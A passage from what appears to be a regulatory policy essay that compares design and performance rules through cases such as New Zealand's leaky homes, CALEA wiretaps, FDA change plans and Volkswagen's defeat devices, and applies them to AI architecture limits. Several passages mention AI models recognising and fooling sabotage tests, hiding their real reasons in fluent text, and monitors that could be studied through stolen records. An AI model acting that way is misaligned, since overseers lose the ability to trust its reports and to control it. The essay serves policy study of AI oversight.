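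In the mid-1990s a Mediterranean style of house became popular in New Zealand, with flat outer walls, balconies and no eaves. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes how wind-driven rain got through cracks in the outer cladding. Many houses had no gap behind the cladding for water to drain away, and from 1995 builders often used untreated timber for the frames, which rotted. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers later estimated that about 42,000 homes had failed and that repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

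The code required buildings to keep out moisture, but officials couldn't easily tell whether a new wall would keep it out for decades. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, found that councils and private certifiers lacked the skill to judge new cladding systems and had little guidance. The Act didn't require inspections during construction. Developers could choose a lenient council or certifier, which led to what May describes as a race to the bottom. By the time owners sued, many of the builders had gone out of business, so councils had to pay a large share.

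This was a good case for a design rule under the test in the Clean Air Act. It was impractical to measure the result at the time of approval, and builders already knew that a drained gap behind the wall limited the damage. New Zealand kept its performance code, but its officially accepted methods later called for a drained gap on riskier designs. A builder who wanted to leave it out had to justify the alternative.

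It is less certain that the move to a performance code caused New Zealand's leaky buildings. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) question that common view in *Weathertight buildings*. Vancouver and parts of the United States had similar trouble with cladding under more prescriptive rules. May thinks New Zealand would have had the problem under such rules too, but would probably have caught it before it became a crisis. *Weathertight homes*, from MBIE, the ministry responsible for building, describes a "perfect storm" in which the 1991 Act was one of several causes.

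Layton also argues that the repair bill overstates the net harm of the reform. He adjusts it in steps:

| Step | NZ$ billion |
|---|---|
| Original estimate, in 2008 prices | 11.3 |
| Converted to 1991 prices | 5.6 |
| Discounted to 1991 at 8% a year | 1.9 |
| Without failures that the old rules would also have allowed | 1.46 |
| Without taxes, which only move money | 1.30 |
| With an allowance for buildings other than homes | 1.43 |

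From 1993 to 2005, New Zealand put up buildings worth NZ$77.44 billion in 1991 prices. Layton calculates that if the new freedom made construction about 1.8% more productive, it would have covered these losses. But he discounts the cost of the repairs and not the value of the buildings. If we discount both, and assume that construction was spread evenly over those years, the break-even figure rises to roughly 3.5%. He also leaves out the illness and stress that leaky homes caused. The reform might still have paid for itself, but only with a bigger productivity gain than he suggests.

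Peter Mumford's thesis *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* examines how to approve a technology whose performance nobody can measure accurately in advance. Mumford calls for new institutions that can gather knowledge from many fields and decide how much risk of failure to accept. He doesn't want to return to the old institutions because their caution would hold back useful inventions.

If Balesni is right that harm from a new architecture may appear only generations later, a company that judged the architecture by its first six months of use could repeat New Zealand's mistake. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model faster than a country can repair 42,000 houses, but a model, unlike a house, might learn which tests its inspectors use.

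### Wiretaps built into telephone networks

By the early 1990s, the FBI feared that digital telephone networks would make court-ordered wiretaps impossible. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone companies to be able to isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to the authorities. In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission extended this requirement to broadband providers and many internet telephone services.

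The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) is probably the closest legal precedent for a duty to keep a system monitorable. It lets the industry decide how to comply. Law enforcement agencies can't require "any specific design of equipment" or prohibit a company from adopting a service or feature. A company that follows a published industry standard counts as complying, but if the standard is deficient, the FCC can set its own requirements. Companies don't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless they provided the encryption and have what they need to undo it.

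A performance rule was feasible here because a company can test a wiretap by checking whether the right calls arrive in full. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to keep their models' reasoning open to an overseer by any method that works, and industry experts could write the technical standard. Such a rule would resemble the shared bounds on monitorability that some OpenAI staff have proposed. But compliance would be harder to check than with a wiretap, because a model can produce fluent text that leaves out its real reasons.

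The access that CALEA requires has also attracted intruders. An early warning came from Greece, where unknown hackers used interception functions in Vodafone's switches to tap more than 100 phones in 2004 and 2005, including the prime minister's. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that hackers linked to China had broken into several American telephone companies. They copied many customers' call records and some information about court-ordered requests from law enforcement. They seem to have entered through ordinary weaknesses in the networks, so CALEA may not have caused the break-in, but the wiretap systems were an especially valuable target.

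The FCC ruled in January 2025 that CALEA also requires companies to secure their networks against unlawful access. It withdrew the ruling in November 2025, after a change of leadership. CALEA spells out companies' duty to provide access in detail, but three decades after Congress passed it, officials still disagreed about how far companies had to protect that access.

A rule that kept AI reasoning readable would create less new access than CALEA did, since developers already store this text. But requiring developers to keep the records for years or share them with inspectors would increase the risk of theft. Thieves could use the records to train a rival model or learn how the company's monitors work. A limit on hidden states wouldn't require such records, but a monitoring duty probably would, so legislators should include security requirements in any law that imposes that duty.

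### Medical software that changes after approval

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began approving medical devices that used machine learning, it typically approved only "locked" algorithms. In a 2019 discussion paper, the agency defined these as algorithms that always give the same result for the same input. A company could test such a device before selling it and know that the tests would still apply afterwards. If the software kept learning from patients, the version in a hospital might soon differ from the one the FDA had approved.

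Locking restricted design in a way that made a performance test meaningful. But it also prevented improvements, because a company that retrained its software might need new approval each time. The FDA therefore proposed approving some future changes in advance. Congress authorized this approach in December 2022. The FDA published final guidance for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

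The company submits what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, a company whose software finds tumours in lung scans could plan to retrain it for three new types of scanner and release each version only if it still finds at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed test set. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. A change outside the plan, such as using the software for a different disease, may need a new application. The plan can include changes that the software makes automatically, if the company explains how it will control them.

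An architecture rule could use the same method for changes made after training. A regulator might approve a looped model for up to four loops if a monitor still catches 98% of sabotage attempts at every setting. The company could then raise the number of loops from two to three without a new review, but not to eight. This would be more flexible than a fixed cap and more predictable than deciding each change separately.

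The method depends on a trustworthy test, which is easier to find in medicine than for general-purpose models. Doctors can eventually confirm whether a patient had a tumour, and nothing would lead a program that reads scans to score below its real ability on a test. A general-purpose model also has far more uses than a medical device, so its developer would find it harder to list the planned changes and their effects.

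### Aviation and learning in operation

European aviation guidance has been stricter about systems that learn in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers models that the developer has "frozen" by the time of approval and excludes systems that continue to learn in operation. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal on AI trustworthiness and invited comments until February 2026.

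Development can continue after a model is frozen. An airline can record where the system performs badly, and the manufacturer can use that data to train a new version on the ground. Each new version goes through assessment before it flies.

Aviation regulators have an unusually strong reason to control how engineers build a system. They generally want the chance of a catastrophic failure from any one cause to be about one in a billion per flight hour. Test flights can't confirm that figure for new software, because a single aircraft would take some 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. Regulators instead examine how engineers specified, built and checked the software. The same reasoning would support an architecture rule if the sabotage it was meant to prevent were too rare to appear in tests but serious enough to matter.

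A freezing rule would exclude only some of the designs that worry AI researchers. It would rule out a model that changed its weights during a task, and perhaps an agent whose hidden memory changed its answers from day to day. But a looped transformer can have frozen weights and still reason at length in hidden states. Aviation's rule also suits small systems with a fixed job, such as recognising a runway. Freezing a general-purpose assistant would sacrifice more, because much of its value may come from learning about the person or company using it.

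### Innovation, lock-in and cheating

Researchers have reached few firm conclusions about which kind of rule works better. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) summarises a workshop with officials from a dozen American agencies. Several participants thought performance rules were preferable in the vast majority of cases. But when the organisers searched the literature and asked colleagues around the world, they found no systematic study comparing the effects of performance rules with those of other kinds. The case for either approach therefore rests mostly on individual examples like these.

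The workshop identified circumstances that favour a design rule, such as when the risk is high and existing technology is known to work well. Performance rules are also harder to apply when nobody can observe performance and officials have to rely on predictions from a model. Participants warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company sincerely interprets its own analysis in the most favourable way. An AI company that designs, runs and marks its own sabotage test could interpret the results in the same way.

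Coglianese (2017) argues in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that regulators shouldn't treat performance rules as a panacea and should pay close attention to how they will enforce them. In a shorter essay, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), Coglianese asks regulators to examine the alternatives just as carefully.

Volkswagen's diesel cars showed that a performance rule can fail even when the result is easy to measure. The cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. American law already banned such software, known as defeat devices. That ban is a narrow design rule meant to keep the performance test reliable. Some limits on opaque reasoning could serve the same purpose, since a model could more easily recognise and fool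 a test if it can reason at length without writing its reasoning down.

Design rules can also steer inventors towards the wrong goal. David Popp's *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003) examined patents for scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from power-plant smoke. Before 1990, new coal plants had to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the gas. Inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run, but had no reason to make them remove more. After Congress introduced tradable pollution permits, a plant could profit from every extra tonne it removed, and new patents improved the removal rate. A limit of twice a reference model's depth might likewise encourage developers to get more hidden reasoning out of the permitted depth, but it would give them no reason to go below the limit or to make the reasoning that remains in text more honest.

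A prescribed design becomes harder to replace as people organise their work around it. Participants in the Coglianese and Nash workshop mentioned inspectors who preferred checking equipment to judging results, and laws that assumed the old approach. One said that adding performance standards to an existing system was like redesigning a finished skyscraper. Montgomery and McLaughlin, however, describe how American rail and aviation regulators changed some of their rules from design standards to performance standards.

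Regulators can also combine design rules with performance requirements. American rules require passenger train carriages to have sections that crumple in a crash, and specify how much of the impact those sections must absorb. An AI rule could similarly cap a model's unreadable depth and require the finished model to pass a sabotage test.

Another option is to regulate how a company manages risk. Coglianese and Crum (2025) favour this for AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* because they consider fixed barriers unrealistic for such a varied and fast-changing technology. A developer would have to identify its own risks, plan how to control them, and keep checking whether the plan worked. The safety cases that AI companies have started to write are a version of this.

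American meat inspection has worked partly this way since the late 1990s. Each plant identifies and monitors the points where contamination could occur, while government inspectors check its plan and test for Salmonella. May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, reports that companies welcomed the flexibility but that many inspectors lacked the scientific training to assess the plans. One plant had repeated problems from January 2001 until the summer of 2002, when its owner, ConAgra, recalled 19 million pounds of beef. May also warns that weak accountability under such systems can lead to subtle forms of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee.

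Any rule based on results also requires someone to decide how much failure is acceptable. May cites a survey of American code officials in which only 20% were comfortable specifying an acceptable loss of life in a building fire. AI regulators would face that question if they had to choose between a monitor that misses 1% of sabotage attempts and one that misses 3%. A design rule lets them avoid giving a number, but it still permits some level of risk. Participants in the 2002 workshop said prescriptive rules could be a "fig leaf" for unexamined uncertainty.

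### When design rules did well or badly

These cases differ most in whether officials could find out about a failure before it spread:

| Rule | Could officials check the result in time? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Double hulls | No, because large spills are rare | Smaller spills, but some poor designs complied and alternatives went unbuilt |
| New Zealand's building code | No, because damage took years to appear | Builders used untested walls, and few people could judge them |
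| CALEA | Yes, by testing a wiretap | Companies kept their choice of design, but the access attracted intruders |
| Locked medical software | Yes, until the software changed | The FDA began approving planned changes in advance |
| Frozen aviation models | Only for the version assessed | Learning moved to the ground, with a check before each new version |

A design rule suited double hulls because the design was proven, inspectors could recognise it, and the only way to judge ships by results was to wait for a disaster. New Zealand's experience shows that dropping prescribed methods is dangerous when nobody can yet judge the alternatives. An architecture rule would have a similar justification if hidden reasoning caused harm that tests revealed too late. Readable reasoning is a less proven safeguard than a second hull, so a regulator would have less reason to make the rule permanent.

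Design rules worked poorly when they specified a visible feature but left out something else that determined the result. The single-tank ships are the clearest example. A rule on loops alone would probably fail in the same way, which is a reason to measure unreadable depth and set separate limits on hidden memory and shared caches.

Design rules also worked badly when regulators promised to accept equivalent designs without first deciding how to compare them. Before an architecture rule took effect, it would need a public test of equivalence, with an agreed monitor, a set of tasks and a maximum difference in how much sabotage the monitor misses. It would also need a deadline for the regulator's answer, because the right to use an equivalent would be useless if a developer had to wait fifteen years to learn how to prove that a new design was as safe as the old one.
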